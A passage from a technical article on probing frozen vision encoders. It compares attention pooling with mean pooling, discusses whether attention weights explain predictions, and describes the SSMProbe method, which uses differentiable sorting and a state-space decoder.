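| SimMIM, ViT-Base | Masked images | 51.5% | 65.1% | 13.6 |
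| BEiTv2, ViT-Base | Masked images | 79.0% | 81.7% | 2.7 |
| DINO, ViT-Base | Self-distillation | 77.3% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| DINOv2, ViT-Base | Self-distillation | 83.2% | 84.0% | 0.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-Large | Image and text | 82.3% | 83.4% | 1.1 |
| SigLIP, ViT-Large | Image and text | 84.1% | 86.1% | 2.0 |
| AIMv2, ViT-Large | Autoregressive | 84.8% | 85.9% | 1.1 |
| DiT, XL | Image generation by diffusion | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 |

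Attention pooling brings only small gains when pretraining has already produced a good summary vector, as with DINO's CLS token, because the query added by the probe mostly duplicates the aggregation done by the encoder's own attention layers. The losses used to train MAE and SimMIM never required a summary vector, so attention pooling builds one for the task from the patch tokens.

The possible gain over mean pooling also depends on how much the patch tokens differ from one another. The difference between an attention-pooled vector and the plain average is

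r − r_mean = Σᵢ (aᵢ − 1/N)(hᵢ − r_mean).

If every token is close to the average, each term is close to zero and the weights hardly matter. This is probably nearly true of Wang and Zhang's supervised ViT, whose patch tokens seem to hold similar summaries. MAE trained its tokens to help reconstruct particular patches, which favors differences between them.

The type of pretraining only roughly predicts the gain from attention pooling. Among MAE encoders, the gain falls from 17.2 points for Small to 7.9 for Base and 3.3 for Large, as the linear probe's accuracy rises from 47.4% to 76.0%. AIMv2 is a generative model like DiT, but it gains only 1.1 points. The baselines also differ. SigLIP summarizes the image with a learned attention layer, but the linear probe reads the average of the patch tokens, so SigLIP's 2.0-point gain is over mean pooling, not over the summary vector that its loss trained.

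Psomas and colleagues also maintain a public leaderboard that now covers 37 encoders. For the self-distilled encoders there, efficient probing uses the CLS token along with the patch tokens, because the pretraining loss acts on the CLS token. A small gain for one of these encoders therefore doesn't show that the patch tokens alone match the CLS token.

DiT gains the most and still has the lowest accuracy in the table, so a large gain doesn't mean that an encoder is good. But the gain can change how encoders rank. MAE's Base model trails BYOL, a self-supervised ResNet-50, by 6.6 points under a linear probe and leads it by 0.5 under efficient probing. CAPI, a Large encoder trained on masked images, moves from 0.8 points behind CLIP to 0.2 ahead. Leads this small could easily come from training noise, so both pairs are better described as tied under efficient probing.

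### Queries, parameters and compute

Most of the benefit arrives with the first few queries. On MAE's Base model, efficient probing gave these ImageNet accuracies:

| Queries | 8 | 12 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.5% |

A single query reached about 71.7% accuracy. Going from one query to eight adds about 3 points, and going from eight to 128 adds less than 1. The total output stays at 768 numbers, so each query contributes fewer as more are added, down to 6 with 128 queries. This may partly explain why accuracy levels off.

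Efficient probing has more parameters than a linear probe, but they don't account for its gain on MAE. Psomas and colleagues tested smaller versions by shortening the output of the value projection, which also shrinks the classifier. With an output of 384 numbers, efficient probing scored 74.9% with about 750,000 parameters, while the linear probe scored 67.7% with slightly more. With 48 queries and an output of 96 numbers, efficient probing still reached 70.3% with just over 200,000 parameters.

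The gain was also larger with fewer labels. With 5% of ImageNet's training images, or about 64 per class, efficient probing scored 60.9% on MAE and linear probing scored 49.6%, a lead of 11.3 points. The lead was 9.3 points with 10% of the images and 7.9 points with all of them.

Attention pooling takes little compute. Wang and Zhang estimate 2.1 million operations per image for a single-query probe, 1.7 million for mean pooling and 1.17 billion for a large transformer probe. Psomas and colleagues found that efficient probing was more accurate than a full transformer block and used less than a tenth of the compute. But one pass through MAE's Base encoder takes 17.6 billion operations, far more than any of these probes, so the choice of probe has little effect on total compute unless the researcher stores the encoder's tokens and reuses them.

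Training time matters more for some encoders than for others. After 10 epochs, efficient probing had reached 99.5% of its final accuracy on DINOv2's Base model but only 79% on MAE's. Its accuracy on MAE was then 60.0%, well below the 67.7% of a fully trained linear probe. A short training schedule can therefore hide the gain from attention pooling on the kind of encoder that benefits most from it.

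Psomas and colleagues also tested whether a pooling rule learned on one dataset is useful on another. They trained efficient probing on ImageNet and then, with no further training, used its pooled vectors to search for similar images in CUB. For MAE, the closest match showed the same species 57.1% of the time, up from 16.3% with the frozen encoder's own summary. On Cars, the figure rose from 12.7% to 34.2%, but BEiTv2's fell from 48.3% to 44.2%. The gains combine the effects of the patch weights and the value projection, which can change an image's nearest neighbours by itself. ImageNet also has many bird classes, so the probe may have learned about birds directly from its labels.

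### The 17-point gain on Kinetics-400

Attention pooling has also produced large gains on video. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) introduced V-JEPA, a vision transformer that learns to predict the features of hidden regions of a video from the visible ones. V-JEPA has no CLS token, so a probe has to pool the 1,568 tokens the model produces for a 16-frame clip.

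Replacing average pooling with an attentive probe raised accuracy on a frozen ViT-Large encoder, using one view of each video. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.7% on Kinetics-400, which covers 400 kinds of human action, and from 50.1% to 66.2% on Something-Something-v2, where the classes depend more on motion. The caption to these results gives the Kinetics gain as 17.3 points, but the two accuracies differ by 17.0.

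Besides reweighting the tokens, the attentive probe added the pooled vector back to the query, passed the sum through a two-layer nonlinear network and a normalisation layer, and then applied a linear classifier. Bardes and colleagues justify the probe by noting that V-JEPA's loss gives no reason to expect classes to be linearly separable in its features. This supports using the nonlinear network more than it supports using attention, because once the weights are set, attention pooling only takes a linear combination of the tokens. Applying the same network to the plain average of the tokens would show how much of the 17 points came from attention and how much from the network.

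The appendix to the same work reports larger gains, which are harder to interpret. V-JEPA improves from 56.7% to 80.8% on Kinetics-400, but the second figure was also obtained with several clips per video instead of one.

In *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition*, Eing, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues (2026) cite the 17-point gain as their reason for not comparing attentive and linear pooling themselves. But they used a larger V-JEPA encoder and a probe with a deeper network, and their task was to recognise acted emotions in faces, so the gain could be larger or smaller than on Kinetics.

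Adding more layers to an attentive probe seems to help much less than the first attentive layer did. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares a four-layer attentive probe with a single-layer one on six video tasks. The deeper probe averaged 1.4 points higher on a ViT-Large encoder and 1.0 points higher on a larger one, but it scored lower on one of the six tasks.

### The nesting argument and its limits

Setting the query to zero gives every token a score of zero, so every weight becomes 1/N and attention pooling turns into mean pooling. Mean pooling is thus one of the settings that an attention probe can choose. If L(u, W, b) is the loss on the training images, then

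min L(u, W, b) ≤ min L(0, W, b),

where the right-hand side is the best that a mean-pooled linear probe can do. With several queries, the same follows from setting them all to zero and making the value projection the identity matrix. In principle, then, the best attention probe fits the training images at least as well as the best mean-pooled probe.

The argument doesn't extend to comparisons with a CLS probe, because the CLS token isn't among the patch tokens that the query averages. It also fails for some probes that use attention. If the value projection shortens the output to 96 numbers, the classifier can't receive the full 768-number average. V-JEPA's probe normalises each token before averaging, which also changes the result.

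Even where nesting holds, it concerns the lowest possible training loss, while a benchmark reports accuracy on new images. The optimiser may fail to find the best weights, and a flexible probe may fit chance patterns in a small training set. CUB has only about 30 training images per species. If most training photographs of one species happen to include the same kind of branch, a query can learn to give branches a high weight, which helps on those photographs but hurts on new ones without the branch. A mean-pooled probe can also use the branch, but it can't raise the branch's share of the average.

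On CUB, a larger content-dependent probe can lose to the plain average. With the supervised ViT, Wang and Zhang's small transformer probe, which lets the patch tokens attend to one another, reached 81.2%, while mean pooling reached 85.1%. The probe's narrow width is a likelier cause than overfitting. It works with vectors of 96 numbers, so it probably can't reproduce the average of 768-number tokens, and the nesting argument may not apply to it. A much larger transformer probe of width 768 scored 85.2%, the same as mean pooling within the spread between runs. If too many parameters were the main problem, this probe should have scored lower than the small one. BEiT shows the same pattern on CUB, with 88.3% for mean pooling, 86.0% for the small transformer and 88.0% for the large one.

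On Cars, with the same supervised ViT, the large transformer reached 68.7% and mean pooling 56.9%. Extra flexibility can therefore add nothing on one fine-grained dataset and about 12 points on another of similar size.

Attentive probes have also scored lower than linear ones on ImageNet. Bardes and colleagues list 86.2% for an attentive probe on the largest DINOv2 model and 86.5% for a linear probe. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they list 85.3% for the attentive probe and 86.2% for the linear one. They took some of the linear results from earlier work that used a different training recipe, so these small differences may not come from pooling.

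When an attention probe scores below mean pooling on test images, comparing their training losses helps to find the cause. If the attention probe's training loss is higher, either the optimiser has missed a better solution or the probe can't represent the plain average. Starting the query at zero addresses the first problem, because training then begins from mean pooling. If the attention probe's training loss is lower, it has overfitted, and fewer queries, stronger regularisation or more labelled images may help.

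## What attention weights show about a probe's decision

An attention probe gives every patch a weight, and researchers often draw these weights over the photograph as a heat map. The probe multiplies each weight by a second number, which depends on the class and doesn't appear on the map. A map that is bright on a bird's head therefore isn't enough to conclude that the probe recognised the bird by its head.

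### Weight, contribution and removal

In a single-query probe with a linear classifier, the score of class c is

w_c·r + b_c = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b_c,  with vᵢ = w_c·hᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the value score of patch i. It is the score that class c would get if that patch had all the weight, excluding the bias. The weight aᵢ is the same for every class, while the contribution aᵢvᵢ differs between classes and can be negative.

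Removing a patch isn't the same as subtracting its contribution, because the remaining weights must again add up to one. If s is the sum Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, removing patch k changes it to

(s − aₖvₖ) / (1 − aₖ).

Suppose an image has four patches, with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and value scores 2, −1, 0 and 1. The probe's score is the weighted sum, 0.8. Subtracting patch 1's contribution of 1.0 predicts that the score would be −0.2 without it. But removing the patch raises the other weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the score becomes −0.4.

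| Patch | Weight | Value score | Contribution | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.78 |

Patch 2 has the second-largest weight and would look important on a heat map, but it counts against the class. Patch 3 contributes nothing, yet removing it raises the score because its weight passes to the other patches. In general, removing a patch lowers the score only if its value score is above s.

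Serrano and Smith used this kind of removal on text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They erased items at the attention layer, which separates the effect of attention from that of the encoder below it. They then renormalised the weights, because otherwise the pooled vector would shrink towards zero as it never did in training. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that they also found that an attention weight combined with its gradient ranked words by importance better than the weight alone. In a one-layer linear probe, the gradient of the class score with respect to aᵢ is vᵢ, so the weight times the gradient equals the contribution.

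*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes leave-one-out removal as intuitive but too computationally demanding for whole transformers. In a single-query probe it takes almost no extra computation, since the formula above gives the effect of removing each token without running the probe again. Covering a patch in the photograph is a different test because it also changes the other tokens, and it requires a new pass through the encoder.

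Contributions to a single class score can also mislead. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes these contributions, but it shifts all the class scores equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference aᵢ(w_A − w_B)·hᵢ stays the same, and it is usually more useful because it shows which patches raised the score for species A relative to a similar species B.

With several queries, each patch has one weight and one value score per query. Its contribution is found by multiplying the weight by the score for each query and adding the results. A map that averages the weights of 32 queries loses this pairing, so a patch can look bright because of a query whose output the classifier barely uses.

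Mean pooling fixes every weight at 1/N before training, so it is easy to predict how the score responds to a change in a token. If hᵢ changes by a small vector δ, the score changes by w_c·δ/N, whatever the rest of the image contains. In a single-query attention probe the change is approximately

aᵢ w_c·δ + aᵢ(vᵢ − s) u·δ.

The second term arises because the new token also gets a new weight, which changes every other weight. The sum of contributions therefore accounts exactly for the score of a given image, but predicting the score of an altered image requires recomputing the weights.

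### Probes with several layers

A probe with self-attention layers mixes the patch tokens again before it pools them. Its last step may still be a weighted average, Σᵢ aᵢ(w_c·zᵢ), but each zᵢ now combines information from many patches. Because the layers in between are nonlinear, the score can't be divided exactly among the original tokens, as with the CLS token. A single self-attention layer also has 196 × 196, or 38,416, attention weights per head for the patch tokens, and these aren't the weights of a sum that gives the class score.

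Wang and Zhang write the output of a probe with attention pooling as g(Σⱼ aⱼ W_V tⱼ), where tⱼ is a patch token, the attention weight aⱼ depends on all the tokens and their arrangement, and g is the rest of the probe. If g is a linear classifier, each patch adds its own term to the output. V-JEPA's probe has a nonlinear network after the pooling step, so its output can't be broken down this way.

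Wang and Zhang call self-attention probes useful "accuracy controls" that expose no fixed position weights for auditing. An accuracy control shows how well a flexible probe can do on the same tokens. On MAE's tokens for CUB, their small transformer probe reached 61.0%, while mean pooling reached 19.4%. Probes designed to be easier to inspect than the transformer can be compared with that 61.0%.

They use "fixed" to mean weights that are the same for every image. A single-query attention probe doesn't have fixed weights either, although its score for each image is an exact sum of contributions. Their requirement is therefore stricter than additivity, since an auditor must be able to know the weights before seeing the image.

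### Do the queries find the object?

Psomas and colleagues studied whether attention maps that cover the object also help classification. For each query or head, they measured the share of its weight that fell inside ImageNet's hand-drawn box around the object. They also measured the entropy of the weights, −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ, which is highest when all patches have equal weight and lowest when one patch has all of it. To estimate how much the probe relied on a query, they replaced its weights with uniform ones and recorded the drop in accuracy.

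Queries with lower entropy and more attention weight inside the box caused larger drops. This held for AIM, V-JEPA and efficient probing, including versions of efficient probing with shorter outputs. The project page for *Attention, Please!* (2026) presents this result under the heading "Localization drives accuracy".

The experiment doesn't establish that causal claim, because part of the correlation is built into the test. If a query's weights are already nearly uniform, replacing them with uniform weights changes almost nothing, so high entropy limits the possible drop. The box measure also depends on entropy. Uniform weights put 40% of their total inside a box that covers 40% of the patches, and a query can exceed that only by being less uniform. Comparing queries of equal entropy, some focused on the object and others on the background, would separate the effect of location from that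 of concentration.

The drop also measures how much the trained classifier depends on a query, not how much information only that query supplies. If two queries provide the same evidence, replacing either one alone may cause only a small drop, while replacing both causes a large one.

Psomas and colleagues also tested the maps as object detectors. They averaged the maps of all the queries and scored them with MaxBoxAccV2, a standard measure of how well a box drawn from a map matches the labelled box. The averaged maps scored 58.5 over seven encoders, against 48.7 for the encoders' own attention. These are the scores next to the accuracy of efficient probing on the same encoders:

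| Encoder | Localization, encoder's attention | Localization, efficient probing | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM, Base | 45.2 | 60.0 | 65.1% |
| MAE, Small | 46.0 | 58.5 | 64.6% |
| MAE, Base | 54.2 | 60.4 | 75.6% |
| MAE, Large | 46.9 | 61.2 | 79.3% |
| iBOT, Base | 57.6 | 63.7 | 79.2% |
| BEiTv2, Base | 47.0 | 61.2 | 81.7% |
| SigLIP, Large | 44.0 | 44.2 | 86.1% |

SigLIP has the highest accuracy and by far the worst localization. SimMIM and MAE's Base model locate objects about equally well but differ by more than 10 points in accuracy. Good localization therefore isn't necessary for high accuracy, and a probe's attention map doesn't reliably show which encoder will classify better. The correlation between queries may still hold within each probe, since those queries use the same encoder.

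To measure how much the queries attend to different regions, Psomas and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each pair of attention maps and subtracted the average from one. On MAE's Base model, this score was 0.65 for efficient probing, 0.59 for AIM and 0.55 for V-JEPA. The heads inside the encoder scored 0.37 at best. In their figures, a query often attends to the same part, such as the tail, beak or feet, in different photographs of birds.

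The separation is far from complete. For the most similar pair of maps, rather than the average, the score for efficient probing fell to 0.22, a cosine similarity of 0.78. Adding a loss that penalised similar maps barely improved accuracy. V-JEPA's rose from 74.1% to 74.3%, while the final accuracy of AIM and efficient probing stayed essentially the same, though both trained faster at first.

Psomas and colleagues also argue that the queries attend to the object instead of relying on shortcuts, such as the water around a fish. Their evidence only partly supports this, because the project page lists backgrounds among the regions that queries consistently attend to, and a labelled box can contain background, such as the branch under a bird. To find out whether the probe uses the branch, a researcher would need to measure how much those patches contribute to its decision and test it on birds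 photographed elsewhere.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing had already argued about whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reported that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention modules don't provide meaningful explanations.

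In the four-patch example, different weights can give the same result. Weights of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8 also produce a score of 0.8, even though the patch that had half the weight before now has none.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but disputed the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. A binary classifier reduces a film review of 179 words to a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same answer.

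The same reasoning applies to attention probes. An image's weights must add up to one, and keeping the probabilities of C classes unchanged adds C − 1 conditions. With 196 patches and two classes, the weights can still vary in 194 independent directions. With CUB's 200 classes, there are more conditions than weights, so usually no other weights give exactly the same probabilities. Different weights that leave the top species unchanged are still much easier to find.

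Finding alternative attention weights for one image doesn't show that another trained probe would produce them. A query has 768 numbers, enough to produce almost any weights for the 196 patches of a single image. But a trained probe must use the same query for all of the roughly 6,000 training images in CUB, which have about 1.2 million patches in total.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on text classifiers that use an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads words in sequence. One test retrained the model with uniform attention weights. For separating two topics in news articles, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly needed. On hospital records of diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. For a probe, this test compares attention pooling with mean pooling, and attention pooling clearly does better on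 MAE.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model with eight random seeds. The attention weights were stable for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Retraining a probe takes little compute because the encoder stays frozen, so anyone who publishes an attention map can check whether it stays similar with a new seed. If the probe has several queries, the researcher first has to match them between runs, since a query for beaks may come third in one run and seventh in the next.

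They also transferred the learned weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDb film reviews, this classifier reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.863 with uniform ones, so the LSTM's weights reflected which words were informative. Finally, they trained models to make similar predictions with different weights. With the weights from such a model, the simple classifier scored only 0.700 on IMDb, but on records of anaemia these weights worked as well as the originals, at 0.932 and 0.931. Convincing alternative weights can therefore exist, but how often they do depends on the task.

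*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the dispute relied mainly on experiments. For a one-layer probe, algebra settles part of it. The weights alone don't explain a class score because they leave out the value scores, while the contributions and the bias add up to the class score exactly. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a partial correction that combines each weight with the size of its transformed vector. Size has no sign, so this correction can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

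More concentrated weights don't remove these problems. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports experiments on three text classification tasks with sparse attention, which favours few inputs. The sparse weights didn't reveal a core set of inputs behind the decisions and agreed less with other measures of importance.

Attention weights can also be similar when the results are opposite. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a particular word. In cases where the models were very likely to use the word, their average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when they failed to avoid it and 0.012 when they succeeded.

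### Tokens that describe other parts of the image

Contributions show how a probe combines tokens, but the information in a token may have come from other positions in the grid. Serrano and Smith note the same limitation in their own tests, which measure the importance of intermediate vectors that the encoder has already transformed.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a small share of patch tokens in several large encoders, including DINOv2, had norms about ten times larger than usual. These tokens mostly belonged to uniform background areas. Linear probes on them were less accurate than probes on ordinary patch tokens at recovering a patch's position and pixels, but more accurate at identifying the class of the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoders were reusing uninformative patches to store information about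 the whole image. When they trained encoders with a few additional tokens for this purpose, called registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues later avoided the retraining in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They traced the outliers to a small number of neurons and redirected those neurons' large activations to an extra token when running the model.

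These tokens make both heat maps and localization scores harder to interpret. A probe may give a large weight to a patch of empty sky because its token holds information about a bird elsewhere in the picture. That would count as poor localization under the box measure, and a reader might mistake it for a shortcut. Plotting token norms helps find such cases. It is best to plot them before the encoder's final normalization layer, which can even out the norms without restoring the missing local information.

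The DINOv2 model that Wang and Zhang used has no registers, so its maps need this check. They did test norms on MAE, where removing 20 patches, chosen by norm, from their ordered probe left average accuracy unchanged on 512 ImageNet images. That result doesn't carry over to DINOv2 because its pretraining is very different.

### Making position visible

An ordinary attention probe can favour certain positions, but only through position information inside the tokens, where it is hard to separate from content. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made part of this preference explicit in a probe for language models. For each head, it adds a term for the token's place t in the text:

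score of token t = q·hₜ + pt.

The number p is learned, and q is the head's query. If p = 0.1, a token ten places later gets e (about 2.7) times as much weight when the content scores are equal. A negative p favours the beginning of the text. As p grows very large, the head uses only the last token.

Averaging usually beat using the last token on one collection of text datasets, while the reverse held on a second. A probe with eight heads mostly outperformed averaging, but it wasn't clearly better than a last-token probe on the second collection, even though it includes that probe as a limiting case. Training may not have pushed p far enough to approach that limit.

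EleutherAI also compared the entropy of the attention weights with the entropy of uniform weights on texts of the same length. Entropy generally rose with the number of heads, so extra heads made each map more diffuse. Some single-head maps were easy to interpret. For example, in a dataset of short biographies, the probe gave high weights to words related to gender.

Anyone can read p from the trained probe, but it may not capture the whole preference for position, because the hidden states can carry position information too. The method would also need adapting for images, because if the patches are numbered row by row, a single p can favour the top or bottom of the picture but not the centre. Learning a separate number for each place in the grid would solve that. The final attention weights would still change from image to image as long as the score included q·hₜ.

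## Building a probe with a visible patch order and fixed position weights

An attention probe computes new weights for every image. Wang and Zhang's SSMProbe keeps its weights fixed after training and instead changes the order of the patches from image to image. A linear scorer first gives each patch token a number, and a router uses these numbers to arrange the patches in a sequence. A decoder, which is a state-space model (SSM), reads the sequence from beginning to end, and a linear classifier turns the decoder's last output into class scores. Training adjusts the scorer, decoder and classifier together.

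### Scoring and sorting the patches

The score of patch i is sᵢ = u·hᵢ, where u is a learned vector of 768 numbers. A single-query attention probe computes the same kind of score before its softmax. SSMProbe then standardises the scores within each image, so only their relative values matter. Multiplying u by ten would make an attention probe's weights far more concentrated but wouldn't change SSMProbe's order.

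An ordinary sort gives the scorer no useful gradient, for the same reason that averaging only the 16 highest-scoring tokens gives none. SSMProbe instead uses a table of fractions, P, in which Pᵢₖ is the share of patch i that goes to place k. Each row and column sums to one. If every entry were 0 or 1, P would describe an ordinary order, with one patch in each place.

Cuturi, Teboul and Vert showed how to compute such a table in *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019). They treat sorting as a matching problem. Each place k has a target value yₖ, and the targets increase along the sequence. With the usual squared cost, putting patch i in place k costs (sᵢ − yₖ)², and the cheapest one-to-one matching arranges the patches by increasing score. A penalty of strength τ, called the temperature, then softens the matching. The calculation starts from the matrix

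Mᵢₖ = exp(−(sᵢ − yₖ)² / τ)

and sets P = M. It then repeats two steps:

1. Divide each row by its sum: Pᵢₖ ← Pᵢₖ / Σₘ Pᵢₘ.
2. Divide each column by its sum: Pᵢₖ ← Pᵢₖ / Σₘ Pₘₖ.

This is the Sinkhorn algorithm. The second step disturbs the row sums that the first step corrected, but the disturbance shrinks with each repetition. For example, a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) becomes (0.80, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.50) after the first step, and (0.62, 0.29) and (0.38, 0.71) after the second. With more repetitions it approaches (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Because the algorithm only rescales whole rows and columns, its result always has the form diag(φ) M diag(ψ), where φ and ψ list the row and column factors (*A Linear Complexity Algorithm for Optimal Transport Problem with Log-type Cost*, 2025).

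With two patches and targets of 0 and 1, the limit has a simple formula. If the patches' scores differ by d, the share of the higher-scoring patch that goes to the second place is

1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ)).

At τ = 0.1, the value Wang and Zhang use, a score difference of 0.5 puts 99% of that patch in second place, and a difference of 0.1 puts 73% there. Equal scores split both patches evenly between the two places. As τ shrinks, the table approaches an ordinary sort.

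Every step is smooth, so gradients can pass from the loss back to the scorer. Cuturi and colleagues differentiate through the iterations because the main alternative requires solving a system of linear equations. SSMProbe runs 20 iterations per image.

### Reading the sequence

The token at place k is a blend of patches:

tₖ = Σᵢ Pᵢₖ hᵢ.

The decoder is a form of S4, a sequence model that Gu, Goel and Ré introduced in 2021. It reads the blended tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary xₖ, called the state, which it updates at each place:

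xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B tₖ, with x₀ = 0.

B is a learned matrix that converts a token into an addition to the state. A is a learned diagonal matrix that shrinks the old state before each addition. After the last place, N, the decoder outputs

r = C x_N + D t_N,

where C converts the state into the vector that the classifier sees, and D passes on the last token directly.

Substituting each state into the next gives the position weights:

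x₁ = B t₁
x₂ = AB t₁ + B t₂
x₃ = A²B t₁ + AB t₂ + B t₃

and, continuing to the end of the sequence,

x_N = Σₖ Aᴺ⁻ᵏ B tₖ.

The output is therefore r = Σₖ Gₖ tₖ, where Gₖ = C Aᴺ⁻ᵏ B for every position before the last and G_N = CB + D. The matrices A, B, C and D are the same for every image, so the position weights Gₖ are too, and anyone with the trained probe can calculate them without any images. Some later state-space models, such as Mamba, have no fixed position weights because their updates depend on the input.

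Each diagonal entry of A governs one component of the state, called a mode. Wang and Zhang give every mode a continuous rate λ with a negative real part and convert it into a factor per place:

μ = (1 + Δλ/2) / (1 − Δλ/2),

where Δ is a learned step size between 0.001 and 0.1. A negative real part guarantees that μ has an absolute value below one, so old information fades instead of growing. With λ = −1 and Δ = 0.1, for instance, μ is about 0.90.

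In five probes trained on MAE's ImageNet tokens, the slowest mode had a factor of 0.990 and the average was 0.307. A factor of 0.990 halves a token's weight about every 69 places, so the first of 196 tokens still has 14% of the last token's weight. At 0.307, a token three places before the last has less than 3% of the last token's weight. The decoder combines the slow and fast modes, and by Wang and Zhang's measure, about 105 places carry 90% of its weight.

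In a decoder with one positive decay factor, training moves informative patches towards the end of the sequence, where memory loss doesn't affect them. An early version of their argument applied this to all decoders, but it isn't true of every decoder with several factors. If the classifier subtracts a mode with factor 0.3 from one with factor 0.99, the last place gets a weight of zero and the place four before it gets 0.95. The factors can also be complex numbers, which make the weights switch between positive and negative along the sequence. To find out which places matter most, an auditor has to calculate the weights Gₖ and combine them with the classifier.

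### A four-token example

Take a decoder with a single mode, a decay factor of 0.5 and no skip connection. Four places then have the weights 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Suppose four tokens, read in this order, have class scores of 2, −1, 0 and 1. The probe's score for the class is

0.125 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.0.

In the reverse order, the token with a score of 2 comes last, and the total is

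0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 1.625.

Mean pooling gives 0.5 for both orders, so only the decoder's result changes with the order. The sizes of the two methods' results aren't comparable, because the decoder's weights add up to 1.875 and those of mean pooling add up to 1. Other orders change the decoder's result more. Putting the tokens in increasing order of class score gives 2.375, the highest possible value, and the opposite order gives −0.5.

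The router must choose one order for all classes before the classifier has produced any scores, so it can't sort patches by class score. It has to find an order that works well across all the classes. For an image of a bird, this might mean putting the head near the end of the sequence whatever the species, so that the decoder gives a high weight to the part that best separates the classes.

### Weights that belong to ranks

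The complete probe's score doesn't depend on the order in which the encoder delivers the patches, even though the decoder depends on the order of its input. Suppose the router gives the four tokens above the scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A hard sort by router score arranges the tokens so that their class scores are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the probe's score is 2.375. Shuffling the tokens before they reach the router doesn't change their router scores, so the sort produces the same sequence and the probe's score is still 2.375.

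The soft version has the same property. Shuffling the tokens shuffles the rows of M in the same way. The Sinkhorn steps treat all rows alike, so the rows of P move with their tokens too. Each blend tₖ is then a sum of the same terms in a different order, so its value stays the same.

SSMProbe as a whole is permutation-invariant, like mean pooling and attention pooling. Wang and Zhang show this with a derivation and with a test in which they shuffled the input tokens. However, one table in their appendix labels the method as not permutation-invariant, which is correct for the decoder by itself but not for the full probe.

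A decoder without a router works differently. In a raster scan, which reads the patches row by row from the top left, the last place is always the bottom right corner of the image. The same position weights then belong to locations:

| Readout | What the fixed weights belong to | Can a patch's weight change with the image? | Does shuffling the final tokens matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | All patches equally | No | No |
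| Attention pooling | It has no fixed weights | Yes | No |
| Raster scan and S4 | Locations in the image | No | Yes |
| SSMProbe | Ranks in the learned order | Yes | No |

SSMProbe thus pools patches by weighting each one according to its rank. The patch with the highest router score gets the same position weight in every photograph, wherever it appears. Location can affect the ranking only if the encoder's tokens retain information about it.

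Combining the two formulas gives the weight of patch i in the output:

r = Σᵢ (Σₖ Pᵢₖ Gₖ) hᵢ.

In the four-token example, a patch split evenly between the last two places would have a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. As in attention pooling, each patch's contribution to a class score can therefore be calculated exactly, but changing one patch may also alter P and shift the other patches' places in the order.

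Fixing the weights by rank restricts the probe. Attention pooling can give nearly all the weight to one patch in one photograph and spread it over fifty in the next. With a hard order, SSMProbe must use the same list of weights for both. Softening the order can only make the weights more even, because each patch then receives an average of the position weights. The total weight stays constant because each column of P adds up to one.

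### How soft the order is

The trained router spreads most patches over many places instead of putting one patch in each place. On CUB with MAE's tokens, Wang and Zhang recorded the largest entry in each row of P, which is the largest share of a patch that any single place receives. The 95th percentile of these shares was 0.047, so about 95% of patches had no share above 4.7% and must have been spread over at least 22 places.

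Some order remains, however. If the scores had no effect on the routing, every entry would be 1/196, or about 0.005, so a largest share of 0.047 is about nine times that. A typical patch is assigned to an approximate region of the sequence rather than an exact position. Drawing the route as a numbered list of patches, for example by sorting their scores, shows a sharper order than the one the decoder uses.

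Soft placement has little effect on slow modes, whose weights barely change over 20 places, but it affects fast modes much more. With a decay factor of 0.5, a hard order would give the last patch a weight of 1. Under soft placement, a patch with no share above 0.047 can't have a weight greater than 0.047 × 2, or 0.094, because the position weights add up to less than 2. A fast mode therefore can't single out such a patch, though it can still give more weight to the group of patches placed near the end.

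The softness is mostly a design choice. Standardisation prevents the scorer from sharpening the order by making all its scores larger, so the fixed temperature largely determines how soft the order is. Wang and Zhang tried several temperatures with MAE on CUB, using five seeds each:

| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 1 iteration | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
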